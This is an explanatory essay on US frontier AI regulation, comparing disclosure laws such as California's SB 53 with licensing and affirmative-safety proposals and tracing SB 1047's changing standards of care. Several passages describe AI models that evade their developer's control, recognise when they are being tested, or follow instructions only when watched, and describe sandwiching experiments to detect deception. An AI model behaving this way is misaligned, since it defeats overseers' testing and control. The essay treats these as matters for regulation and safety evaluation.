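# Proof of Safety or Disclosure: Two Approaches to Regulating Frontier AI

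## What separates a duty to prove safety from a duty to disclose?

Frontier AI regulation governs the most capable general-purpose AI models and the companies that build them, and it follows two approaches. Under a disclosure regime, a developer must publish its safety plans, describe the risks it found in each model and report serious incidents, but it still decides whether to release the model. The other approach requires an affirmative safety demonstration, in which the developer must present evidence that the risk is below an acceptable level before taking a step such as release. California, New York and Illinois have all enacted frontier laws since September 2025, and all three rely mainly on disclosure. None of them requires an official to judge a model safe before its release.

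A company might run the same tests and write up the same results under either approach. The outcomes differ when the results are inconclusive, as they often are with frontier models.

### The models and risks that the laws cover

California's SB 53 defines a "foundation model" as one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including those used in later rounds of training. The heavier duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", one whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois followed California in using these two figures, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

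Training compute is a convenient legal trigger because a company can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet measure what the model will be able to do. But it is a crude measure of danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that no finding in machine learning tied 10^26 operations to catastrophic potential; supporters defended the threshold as a rough way to catch the next generation of models. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the threshold. Models in that family improve when they use more compute on each answer, which a count of training operations does not include. It is also unclear whether a developer should count the compute used to generate artificial training data, or used on a run that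 failed and had to restart.

Ball and Ramakrishnan would rather target companies, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. They concede that this would miss dangerous models built behind the frontier. The $500 million revenue test adopts part of their idea, but revenue is probably a better measure of who can afford compliance than of who is doing risky work, since a well-funded start-up with few customers could train a frontier model and escape the heavier duties. In New York, an early State Senate bill text instead counted a developer as large once it had spent over $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. The final law adopted California's definition of the covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). California's thresholds may change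 too, because the state's Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after, whether the legislature should update them.

The three states also share a definition of catastrophic risk. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not count a fall in a company's share price as damage, and it excludes risks from information that anyone could find elsewhere in much the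 same form.

This definition specifies the size of the harm but not its probability. AGORA's text of SB 53 does not set a probability, such as one in 10,000, above which a developer must hold a model back. Instead, each large developer describes the thresholds it has chosen in its frontier AI framework, the published plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk.

### Who loses when the evidence is unclear

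The burden of proof determines which side loses when the evidence does not settle the question, and the standard of proof sets how strong the evidence must be. SB 53's whistleblower protections use both. Suppose a risk assessor sues her employer for punishing her after she reported a danger. She must first show that her report more likely than not contributed to the punishment. The burden then passes to the company, which must show by "clear and convincing evidence", a stricter standard, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. If the company's records leave that second point in doubt, she wins, whereas she would have lost on the same records had the legislature left the burden with her.

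No clause like this applies to the release of a model. A California developer never has to show that its model is safe, so doubt about safety has no legal consequences for the developer when it releases the model.

Regulation and liability also differ in timing. Regulation sets conditions on what a company does, whether or not anyone has been harmed. Liability lets an injured person, or sometimes the state, sue for compensation after harm occurs, and whoever sues normally has to prove that the company was careless and that its carelessness caused the loss. The prospect of paying damages gives companies a reason to take care in advance. But a court considers the case only after the harm is done, and the damages from a catastrophe could exceed what a company can pay.

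The two duties can operate side by side. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that developers already owe a duty of reasonable care under ordinary tort law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* leaves existing duties and remedies intact, but gives private citizens no new right to sue over a breach of the Act.

The difference between the two duties matters in practice mainly because safety tests don't usually give clear answers. The second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-deployment testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. It adds that reliable testing has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. Policymakers face what the report calls an "evidence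 dilemma", in which acting early may entrench measures that do not work, while waiting for firm evidence leaves society exposed in the meantime.

A hypothetical case can show how different rules deal with this. A company has a new model that outscores most virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting. In a small trial, novices who used the model got slightly further with a harmless laboratory procedure than those who didn't, but the difference could be due to chance. The company added filters, outside testers found two ways around them, and the company has since blocked both. Nobody knows whether the model would help an amateur make a pathogen.

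### Five kinds of rule, from weakest to strongest

The order below follows how far doubt counts against release.

| Rule | Who must show what | To whom, and when | If the responsible party shows nothing | If the evidence is ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer reports its plans, findings and incidents | The public and a state office, by the day of release and after incidents | The developer risks a fine | The developer may release |
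| Disclosure with outside audit | The developer does the same, and an auditor reports whether it complied | The public and the state, once a year | The developer risks a fine | The developer may release |
| Reasonable care | Whoever sues shows that the developer took too few precautions | A court, usually after harm | The claim fails | The developer may release, at its own legal risk |
| Suspension power | The government shows a specified danger | A court or a named official, whenever the evidence emerges | The model stays available | The model stays available |
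| Approval | The developer shows that risk is below a set limit | A regulator, before release | The model stays off the market | The model stays off the market |

Under a disclosure law, a company can release a model without showing that it is safe, as long as it makes the required disclosures. The company in the invented case would break SB 53 if it published nothing about its risk assessment, and the state attorney general could seek up to $1 million for the violation. It would also break the law if it misled the public about catastrophic risk, unless its statement was reasonable and made in good faith. But it could publish a summary of the trial, state that it could not exclude the danger, and release the model the same day. Any pressure not to release it would have to come from customers, investors, journalists or the company's own staff.

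An outside audit makes the published account harder to fake. Illinois will require one every year from 2028, and Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the change as a move beyond self-reported compliance towards independent verification. The auditor sees unredacted documents, and the developer may not tie the fee to the result. But the auditor judges whether the developer has substantially complied with the statute. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the audit report to include departures from the rules and the quality of internal controls, but not a verdict on whether a model is safe enough to release. So an auditor could catch our company skipping a test it had promised to run, but would pass it if it ran the test and got an unclear result. And because the audit is annual, the model might already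 have been on sale for months by the time of the audit.

Under a duty of reasonable care, courts can judge the decision to release a model. This is the ordinary negligence standard, which requires a company to take the precautions that a reasonable person would take, given the likelihood and size of the harm and the cost of preventing it. One common way to apply it is to multiply the loss by its probability and compare the product with the cost of the precaution. For a loss of $1 billion with a probability of one in 1,000, the product is $1 million, so a company that refused to spend $200,000 on removing the risk would look careless. If the probability were one in a million, the product would be $1,000 and the refusal would look sensible. Our company has no idea which probability is closer to the truth. It may release the model, but a court could later find that it should have responded to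 this uncertainty with more testing or tighter access. If the evidence at trial doesn't settle whether the company took reasonable care, the claimant loses. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have put such a duty into statute.

A suspension power lets the state act before any harm occurs, but the state bears the burden of proof. Ambiguous results therefore favour the company, as they do under disclosure. The power's usefulness depends heavily on the standard of proof. Officials could do little about the invented model if they had to show clear and convincing evidence of danger, but if they needed only reasonable cause to suspect it, the trial and the two broken filters might be enough for a temporary halt. (SB 53 uses that low standard in its whistleblower chapter, where a court can issue a temporary order once an employee shows reasonable cause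 to believe the company has broken the rules.) Officials also need evidence, and the company holds most of it, which is one reason to combine a suspension power with disclosure.

Approval reverses the default, so a model stays unreleased until its developer shows that it is safe enough. *Affirmative safety* (Wasil, Clymer and colleagues, 2024) proposes that regulators name categories of risk and set a limit for each, and that developers then show they are below it. Its illustrative limit for AI-enabled biological weapons is one in 100,000. The approach comes from industries such as nuclear power, where applicants must show that a reactor design's expected frequency of core damage is below once in 10,000 years. The company in our example could not meet a test like that with a small, inconclusive trial, so it could not release the model until it had better evidence. Here too, much depends on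 the standard of proof. Demanding near-certainty might amount to a ban, since nobody knows how to provide it, while accepting a plausible written argument would make approval close to a filing requirement. Delay by the regulator can matter as much as silence from the developer. If a statute treated applications as granted after 90 days without a decision, the public would again bear the risk when safety was in doubt.

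The typical error under a duty to disclose is that a dangerous model reaches users before people have finished arguing over its tests, while the typical error under a duty to prove safety is that a harmless and useful model goes unused. Which error is worse depends on how large the harm could be and how much benefit is lost to delay. A legislature takes a position on that question when it assigns the burden of proof, even if it doesn't intend to.

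The ranking describes legal defaults, and practice may differ. A company facing ruinous damages for carelessness may well hold back a model that a government reluctant to use its power to suspend models would have allowed.

### Mixed laws and loose labels

Few real statutes fit a single row of the table. SB 53 is called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but it requires large developers to comply with their frameworks as well as publish them. If our company's framework said that it would release a model only if it could rule out biological risk, releasing this one would be unlawful. That is a small proof requirement inside a transparency law, though the company wrote it and can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. SB 1047 would have combined its duty of care with a requirement that developers submit safety plans. Ball and Ramakrishnan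 describe a range of measures between bare transparency and the oversight of nuclear plants, which involves site licences and constant inspection. These measures include a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for especially risky decisions.

"Licensing" is just as ambiguous. Strictly, a licence is a permission that an official can refuse on the merits. From January 1, 2027, New York will bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have a current disclosure statement on file and have paid their share of the regulator's costs. Illinois has a similar rule. New York's rule resembles licensing because a company may not operate without the filing. However, the items that the New York State Senate text lists for the statement are the company's names, addresses, major owners and contact people, which a developer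 could supply truthfully however badly its models performed in tests.

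## What would developers have to prove under the licensing proposals?

Since at least 2023, prominent figures have supported a licence that an official could refuse because of what a model can do. Jason Matheny, who ran the research organisation RAND, asked for one in Senate testimony that April. After a hearing in May, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told senators in written answers that he supported risk assessments before deployment as part of a licensing requirement (quoted in Salvador, 2024, *Certified Safe*). Researchers and legislators then proposed very different requirements for a licence. The strictest schemes would require a developer to show that the chance of a catastrophe was below a fixed number, while a bill that two senators introduced in 2025 would only require it to let the government test its model. None of these schemes has become law in the United States.

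### The calls of 2023

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al., 2023) considers requiring a licence to develop a model as well as one to deploy it, since a model can have large effects before its broad release. The development licence might require protection against theft, a register of safety incidents and a risk assessment before each new training run. As precedents, the paper cites US rules that require a special certificate before anyone may test an experimental aircraft, and that require most people who hold certain dangerous pathogens to register with the government and accept inspections.

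Their scheme would have let developers release a model even if its risk assessment was inconclusive. They sketched rules that tied the conditions of each model's deployment to its assessed risk. A developer would not deploy a model with severe risks that safeguards could not reliably reduce, and should consider deleting it. If only some uses were dangerous, the developer could release the model with guardrails such as identity checks on customers. For a "notably inconclusive" assessment, they suggested keeping the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) away from high-risk recipients and watching closely for new dangers. If perhaps 12 months then passed without clear evidence of severe risk, the regulator could class the model as posing no severe risk.

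The hypothetical company with the virology model would probably get it to market on those terms. But an assessor who read the small trial as the discovery of a severe risk, rather than as inconclusive, could block the model based on the same data.

Anderljung and colleagues also worried that premature rules might lock in poor tests, and that heavy ones might burden the research on reliability and safety that regulators want more of. Their proposed initial standards included risk assessments, outside scrutiny and monitoring after release. State laws have since adopted versions of these standards, mostly by requiring developers to describe these measures or have them audited, but have not adopted the licensing requirement.

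In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced a legislative framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). The framework would have covered "sophisticated general purpose AI models (e.g. GPT-4)" and models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, DailyAI's *Senators propose licensing for powerful or “high risk” AI models* (2023) reported. To hold a licence, a company would have needed to maintain programmes for risk management, pre-deployment testing, data governance and incident reporting, and the oversight body could have audited it.

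Those conditions, which Salvador quotes, concern a company's procedures and set no level of risk. A developer could plausibly meet all of them by testing its model properly, even if the results were unclear. Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed bill by the end of that year, but AGORA's *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023) still lists the framework as proposed and not enacted.

### A ceiling on compute, with a gate beneath it

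*Taking control* (Miotti, 2025) goes much further. The paper first appeared in 2023, with Akash Wasil as co-author, as advice to the governments attending the UK's AI Safety Summit. It recommends a worldwide ban on training any model with more than 10^24 operations, except inside a single international laboratory. It also proposes a lower "danger threshold" but gives no figure for it. A company could train a model between the two limits only after convincing a regulator that the risk of human extinction was acceptably low. The state laws' threshold for a frontier model is 100 times higher than the paper's ceiling, so the scheme would ban outright every model that those laws cover.

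Miotti criticized responsible scaling policies, voluntary documents in which a company says what it will do if tests reveal dangerous capabilities. These policies treat a model as safe until an auditor shows otherwise, and Miotti calls this self-defeating when the harm is extinction, because nobody could respond after it happened. The paper also argues that the tests would need a complete list of dangerous scenarios and capabilities, which does not exist.

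Instead, a developer would have to show that it understood and controlled its system. Miotti's examples include evidence that the developer knows how the system reaches its conclusions, that the system cannot deceive people on its own initiative, and that breaking its safeguards would cost an attacker more than, say, $100,000. The paper concedes that "AI experts do not know how to show affirmative safety". Companies would have to invent the methods, and until they did, no developer could in practice qualify for a license.

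### "Affirmative safety", step by step

Wasil was also the lead author of *Affirmative safety*, which turned the principle into a procedure in 2024 and dropped the ceiling. The procedure starts with the regulator's limits. Wasil and colleagues give example limits for eight categories of risk and stress that the numbers are illustrations.

| Illustrative limit | Risks |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | AI-enabled biological weapons; offensive cyber capabilities; other major threats to national security; widespread loss of control over AI systems |
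| 1 in 10,000 | Widespread increases in discrimination; misinformation that threatens national security or democratic institutions |
| 1 in 1,000 | An unprecedented concentration of power, or an unexpected economic shock, without adequate preparation |

The limits have no unit, so they could apply to each model, each company or each year. If the limit of 1 in 100,000 applied per model and developers released 50 models a year, each exactly at the limit, the yearly chance of such an event would be about 1 in 2,000. Nuclear regulators had to settle this sort of detail. Their limit on core damage is a frequency per year, and their goal for deaths from reactor accidents is 0.1 percent of certain other risks that people already face.

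The developer then gathers technical evidence, which Wasil and colleagues sort into three kinds. Behavioural evidence comes from a model's outputs, and it is more persuasive when testers use more numerous and varied inputs and try harder to provoke bad behaviour. One possible source is an experiment called sandwiching, in which a novice helps train a model on a task and an expert then checks whether it learned to do the task correctly or only to give answers the novice would accept. If the model fools the novice, the training method does not reliably prevent deception.

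Cognitive evidence concerns what happens inside the model. Two models can behave identically in every test even if one follows instructions only when it infers that someone is watching. A developer might have to pick out the deceptive models from a batch of 100 by examining only their internal workings, without knowing how many there were. The developer might also have to predict how its own model would behave in new situations. Developmental evidence comes from how the developer built the system, and ideally includes mathematical proof that the design keeps the model within set bounds.

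Outputs were by far the easiest of these to study in 2024. Wasil and colleagues acknowledged that research into model internals had not yet produced a finding that would meaningfully strengthen a safety argument, and that formal guarantees for frontier systems were rare. But they warned that outputs could mislead, since some models could already recognise when they were being tested.

Operational evidence covers the company itself. The developer might have to show that its model weights would be hard to steal, and that it had a plan for alerting the government and withdrawing a model in an emergency. It might also need a sufficient score on an independent assessment of its safety culture. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs such assessments at nuclear plants, where experts watch operations, read documents, interview staff and review past decisions.

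Finally, the regulator reviews all of this and decides whether the developer is keeping each risk below its limit. This is the least developed part of the proposal. Wasil and colleagues give no method for converting red-team results (findings from testers who act as attackers) and staff interviews into a probability, and they do not say how confident the regulator must be. A company could submit careful evidence that placed a risk somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10 million, and the regulator would have to decide whether that met the limit.

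A range that wide is realistic. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) also recommend the affirmative approach in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, but they accept that estimates for rare or novel catastrophes may give only a very broad range. They suggest allowing for this by setting limits with a margin of safety, which would make more of the uncertainty count against the developer.

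### "Certified Safe": approval from design to release

Salvador's scheme is the most detailed of the group. It would create a Federal AI Administration inside the Department of Energy, with a five-phase process modelled mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies new types of aircraft.

A developer planning a new model first consults the agency informally and reports how much compute it plans to use. Projects above 10^26 operations enter the process, and the agency may also require it for projects that are slightly smaller or have unusual features.

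The developer must obtain a Training Authorization before training starts. A Board of independent machine-learning experts and agency officials examines the application, which describes the model's design and training data, the training timeline, the safety measures and the security of the data centres. The developer must also predict how capable the model will be at various checkpoints (versions saved partway through training). It has good reason to predict accurately, because guessing too high means paying for protections it doesn't need, and guessing too low may lead the Board to pause the run.

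During training, the agency inspects the work while the developer tests each checkpoint against its predictions. The Board could halt training if, a third of the way through, the model already matched the best existing systems and looked likely to improve much further. The agency and the developer also agree on a list of requirements for the finished model, called the Certification Basis, and a plan of experiments to show that the model meets each one. The agency leads on the requirements and the developer on the experiments.

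Such requirements can be very exact. Aviation rules, for example, require an airliner's emergency lights to provide the required illumination for at least 10 minutes after an emergency landing. Salvador offers no equivalent list for AI, saying that an adequate one would probably be longer than the report. One sample requirement is a sufficiently low rate of harmful answers on a standard test of social bias. Early requirements might have to be broad principles, since regulators would have little experience and nobody yet understands the models well. The proposal describes in detail who signs which document and when, but leaves most of what developers must prove to be decided later.

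The fourth phase determines whether the developer may release the model. The developer runs the agreed experiments, which may include red-teaming, benchmark tests and checks on safeguards and security. Testers must try to draw out the model's worst behaviour, using whatever methods its future users would have. Where no single experiment can show whether a requirement is met, the developer writes a structured argument, breaking the claim into smaller ones and giving evidence for each. The Board has full access to the model and repeats a sample of the experiments, preferably without telling the developer which ones.

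If the Board cannot verify that a model meets a requirement, it may ask for more evidence or conclude that the model fails. The developer can then alter the model, which means repeating many of the tests, or narrow the planned release so that the requirement no longer applies. The company with the virology model, for example, might have to run a much larger trial, or it might offer the model only to vetted laboratories in the meantime.

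An approved developer receives a deployment card that states where and how it may release the model, and any other deployment is illegal. The fifth phase lasts as long as the model remains in use and includes periodic tests, incident reports and inspections. The agency can suspend or revoke the certificate during this phase.

*Certified Safe* is still only a proposal. Salvador identifies five major obstacles, including the lack of reliable experiments and the possibility that a company would quietly use an uncertified model for its own work.

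### The 2025 bill requires participation

Hawley and Blumenthal returned to the subject on September 29, 2025, when they introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. It would apply to systems trained with more than 10^26 operations. The Department of Energy would have 90 days to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program. The program would offer standardised and classified testing, use skilled red teams and look for outcomes such as loss of control or a foreign adversary using a system as a weapon. Each participating developer would receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

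On request, the developer would have to hand over whatever the programme needed. That could include the system's code, training data and weights, its "interface engine or other implementation", and details of its training and architecture. These are among a company's most valuable secrets, and the disclosure laws require nothing comparable.

A developer could not deploy its system until it complied with the duties to take part and supply materials. The ban would cover any release outside the developer's custody, including an open-source release, but not use inside the company. A breach would carry a penalty of at least $1 million a day, whereas SB 53 sets $1 million as the maximum for an entire violation.

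However, the developer would not have to pass any test. The bill sets no acceptable level of risk and gives the department no power to refuse a release based on test results. A company that took part fully could deploy its model the day after receiving an alarming report. Officials might still delay a release in practice, because the bill sets no deadline for finishing an evaluation and no limit on how often they may ask for more material. Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a trade blog's analysis, called the arrangement a "de facto regulatory scheme" that was bound to grow into an active one, and noted that the bill provided no new funding.

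The senators kept licensing open as a possibility. Within 360 days of enactment, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, with recommendations on certification and licensing based on the test results, and update it every year. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. In June 2026, LegisLetter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938* (2025), listed the latest action as the bill's referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

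| Proposal | Regulated step | Standard | Evidence | Decision-maker | Result of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anderljung and colleagues | Deployment, and possibly development | No severe risk without reliable safeguards | Tests of capability and controllability; outside scrutiny | Licensing regulator | Release with limits and monitoring |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Development | The company runs the required safety programmes | Programme records and audits | Independent oversight body | Licence possible if the programmes are in place |
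| Miotti | Training between two compute thresholds | Extinction risk acceptably low | Proof that the developer understands and controls the system | National or international regulator | No training |
| Wasil and colleagues | Development and deployment | Each risk below a set number | Technical and operational evidence | Regulator | No development or deployment |
| Salvador | Training and deployment | Every item on an agreed list | Agreed experiments and structured arguments | Federal agency, through a Board | More tests, a narrower release or none |
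| Risk Evaluation Act | Deployment | Taking part and supplying materials | Code, data, weights and technical details on request | Energy Department checks participation only | Release allowed |

### Who holds the information

Supporters of approval argue that developers should bear the burden of proof because they hold the information and create the risk. A company knows how it trained its model, has the model before anyone else, and chooses which tests to run. It also collects most of the reward from a successful release, while the public would bear the losses from a catastrophe. Salvador argues that approval gives companies a reason to share what they know and invest in better ways to measure safety.

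In the virology example, suppose the company could repeat its small trial with 400 novices. Under a disclosure law it has little reason to pay for this, since it may already release the model, and a clear finding of danger would bring bad publicity and perhaps a lawsuit. If the company needed approval, the larger trial may be the only way it could release the model. But it would also have a strong motive to make the results look good, which is why Salvador wants officials to repeat experiments themselves. An agency without the staff for that would depend on the applicant's account, and Anderljung and colleagues warn that such dependence makes it easier for an industry to capture its regulator.

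Critics can accept all of this and still oppose requiring approval before release, because a government can get the information without delaying a model. The 2025 bill would give officials the weights and the training data. Congress could pair that access with the power to suspend models, as proposals made in 2026 would. According to a proposal from the Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank, the main task of frontier regulation for now is arguably to help policymakers and the public understand the risks. Mandatory reporting and testing can help them do so.

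The critics also argue that placing the burden of proof on the best-informed party works well only if that party can find the answer. A drug company may not know whether its product is safe, but it knows which trial to run. AI developers often don't know which test to run, as Miotti concedes. Carpenter and Carson Ezell (2024) list deep uncertainty about AI's harms as one reason approval may suit frontier models poorly.

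This reply considerably weakens the argument from information, because officials could use compulsory access to get most of what developers already know. But access alone would not produce studies that nobody has run, and somebody would have to order or pay for the 400-person trial.

The argument based on who creates the risk is harder to answer because it doesn't depend on the developer knowing more than anyone else. A company that knows no more than its regulator still chooses to expose other people to the danger.

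## What did SB 1047's duty of reasonable care require, and why was it vetoed?

California's SB 1047 never became law either, but it got much further than the licensing schemes. State Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on February 7, 2024. In late August the Assembly passed it by roughly three to one and the Senate by 30 votes to 9, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve versions. A developer's duties depended on what it could rule out about its model in the early versions, but by the last version compliance depended mostly on how carefully the developer had acted.

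### From ruling out danger to taking care

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) centred on a "positive safety determination". A developer could make one only if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility that a covered model has a hazardous capability" or came close to having one, after allowing for a margin of safety and for later modifications. A hazardous capability meant the ability to enable a harm, such as a mass-casualty weapon or a cyberattack causing $500 million in damage, that would be significantly harder to cause without the model. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had retrained the model to bring it out.

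Developers did not have to prove a model safe before release, because they could release it without the determination. Making the determination lifted duties they would otherwise have had. Developers made it themselves and certified it, under penalty of perjury, to a new state office called the Frontier Model Division, which had no power to approve or reject it. A developer that couldn't make the determination had to secure the model, build a way to shut it down, write a safety protocol and test the model after training. It could then release the model with reasonable safeguards, unless an "unreasonable risk" remained.

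In April the legislature made the determination optional by changing "require" to "authorize" in the California Legislature's *SB1047 California Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It also renamed the determination a "limited duty exemption", a more accurate label.

The June 5 version of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) lowered the standard for the exemption. A developer now had to "provide reasonable assurance" that the model had no hazardous capability and would not come close to having one. The bill specified only that the phrase did not mean "full certainty or practical certainty". It also excused a good-faith mistake about the exemption if the developer reported it within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until the other duties were met.

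Two weeks later, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed a larger change. Its analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), set out amendments that abolished the exemption, so every covered model would carry the full duties. The amendments also changed what "reasonable assurance" covered. A developer's protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and had to name tests sufficient to support that. Because risk depends on safeguards as well as capability, a model with dangerous capabilities could now meet the standard if its safeguards were strong enough.

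From 2028 a developer would also have needed a certificate of compliance from an accredited private auditor before releasing a model. This requirement was probably the closest the bill came to approval regulation, although the committee insisted that it did not create a "state-sponsored licensing regime".

The bill held the original developer responsible for copies of its model that other people fine-tuned (trained further on new data) with up to nearly a third of the compute that defined a covered model. The committee itself wrote that it was "not clear" that a developer could guarantee a model's safety across so much retraining. OpenAI had said that a model's behaviour starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). By comparison, GPT-4 was originally trained on 13 trillion tokens, according to leaked and possibly unreliable figures.

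On August 15 Wiener replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" throughout the bill. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that models can behave unexpectedly and that nobody could foresee every potential harm. The same amendments removed the penalty of perjury and the Frontier Model Division.

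The hypothetical company with the virology model, whose small trial was inconclusive, would have fared differently under each text.

| Version | Standard | What the standard governed | The virology company |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Reasonably exclude a hazardous capability | Exemption from most duties | No exemption; may release if reasonable safeguards leave no unreasonable risk |
| June 5 | Reasonable assurance that there is no hazardous capability | Exemption from most duties | Probably no exemption; same rule on release |
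| Committee amendments, June | Reasonable assurance against an unreasonable risk | The safety protocol for every covered model | In breach if its tests cannot supply that assurance |
| August | Reasonable care to prevent an unreasonable risk | Protocol, tests and safeguards for every covered model | May release if it took reasonable care, unless the remaining risk is unreasonable |

In the February, June and final texts, the Attorney General had to bring the case, and nothing in the enforcement sections moved the burden of proof to the developer. But the August wording changed what the state would have to prove. Under the committee's wording, the state could point to the inconclusive trial and argue that the company lacked the assurance the law required. Under the August wording, an inconclusive trial was not in itself a breach, so the state would have to show that a careful company would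 have tested more, added safeguards or held the model back.

### What the final bill required

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to the governor, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million in computing power. When the committee wrote its analysis in June, the most advanced models had used roughly a tenth of that compute. From 2027 a state agency would have updated the compute threshold every year, but only the legislature could have changed the dollar threshold, apart from adjustments for inflation.

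The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from the use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or a model that, under limited oversight, did something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted. The bill didn't define "mass casualties". It excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, but Calvin noted that harm would still count if a model used expert synthesis to turn obscure virology papers into a usable weapon.

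Several duties applied before training began. The developer had to protect the model against theft and misuse. It also had to be able to promptly shut down training and every copy of the model it controlled, but not copies that other people had downloaded. The developer had to write a safety and security protocol covering its protections, its testing procedure and the conditions for a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether it had complied. It had to publish a redacted copy, follow the protocol as written and put senior staff in charge of compliance.

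Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing or materially enabling a critical harm. It had to keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to implement appropriate safeguards. The bill prohibited release if there was "an unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a critical harm. It also prohibited the developer from using such a model internally for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. Most of the licensing proposals did not clearly cover internal use.

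After releasing a model, the developer had to undergo yearly outside audits, beginning in 2026, and submit a yearly statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. The first statement was due within 30 days after release, so it could not serve as an application for permission. The developer also had to report safety incidents to the Attorney General within 72 hours.

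The Attorney General could sue over any violation, but a developer faced a civil penalty only if its violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent risk to public safety. The penalty could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30 percent for later ones, or $10 million and $30 million for a model whose training compute cost $100 million. The bill did not require such harm or risk for an injunction, which is a court order to do something or to stop. However, Calvin pointed out that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary".

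Under the earlier texts, a court could impose penalties without any harm, but could order a company to stop only in response to harm or an imminent risk. The August amendments reversed these conditions, which on paper made it somewhat easier to stop a release before anyone got hurt. The final text also kept the threat of legal action by the Attorney General against companies in breach. Because the amendments restricted penalties, they are easy to misread as a retreat from all enforcement before harm, and TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* incorrectly reported that the state had dropped the threat of legal action.

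### Reasonable care and the Hand formula

SB 1047 would have held developers liable only if they violated it, and its central duties were to take reasonable care. A developer that had met those duties could have argued that it owed nothing under the bill even after a disaster. News reports often gave the impression that the bill imposed strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. The Hill, for example, wrote that the bill sought to hold developers liable for severe harm caused by their models, and did not mention fault.

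The ban on release is a harder case because it did not mention care. On a literal reading, a developer could test diligently, conclude in good faith that its model was safe enough, and still break the law if a court later found the risk unreasonable. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes a very similar ban in an early version of New York's RAISE Act as "strict liability". But harm alone would not establish that the risk was unreasonable. A court would still have to make much the same judgement as in a negligence case. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, from the bill's backers, defined an unreasonable risk as one that a reasonable person would not find reasonable.

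A court can judge whether care was reasonable by comparing a precaution's cost with the expected loss. Under the Hand formula, which Judge Learned Hand stated in 1947, failing to take a precaution is negligent if B < P × L, where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the loss and L is its size. If the precaution would only reduce the risk, P is the amount by which it lowers the probability.

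Suppose a developer could buy a $20 million safeguard against a $500 million harm. The safeguard breaks even if it cuts the probability of the harm by four percentage points. A five-point cut prevents an expected loss of $25 million, so the developer should buy it, but a three-point cut prevents only $15 million, so a careful developer may do without it.

A developer can therefore take reasonable care and still leave a substantial risk. If the original probability was 8 percent and the first safeguard reduced it to 3 percent, a second $20 million safeguard that removed the rest would be worth at most $15 million, so the formula would not require it. The remaining 3 percent is 3,000 times the limit of 1 in 100,000 that Wasil and colleagues suggested for their most serious categories of risk.

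The ban on release might still apply, because holding a model back is also a precaution. Its cost is the value that the company and its customers would forgo. If the model was worth $200 million to them, an expected loss of $15 million would probably not make its release unreasonable, but if it was worth only $10 million, the same expected loss probably would.

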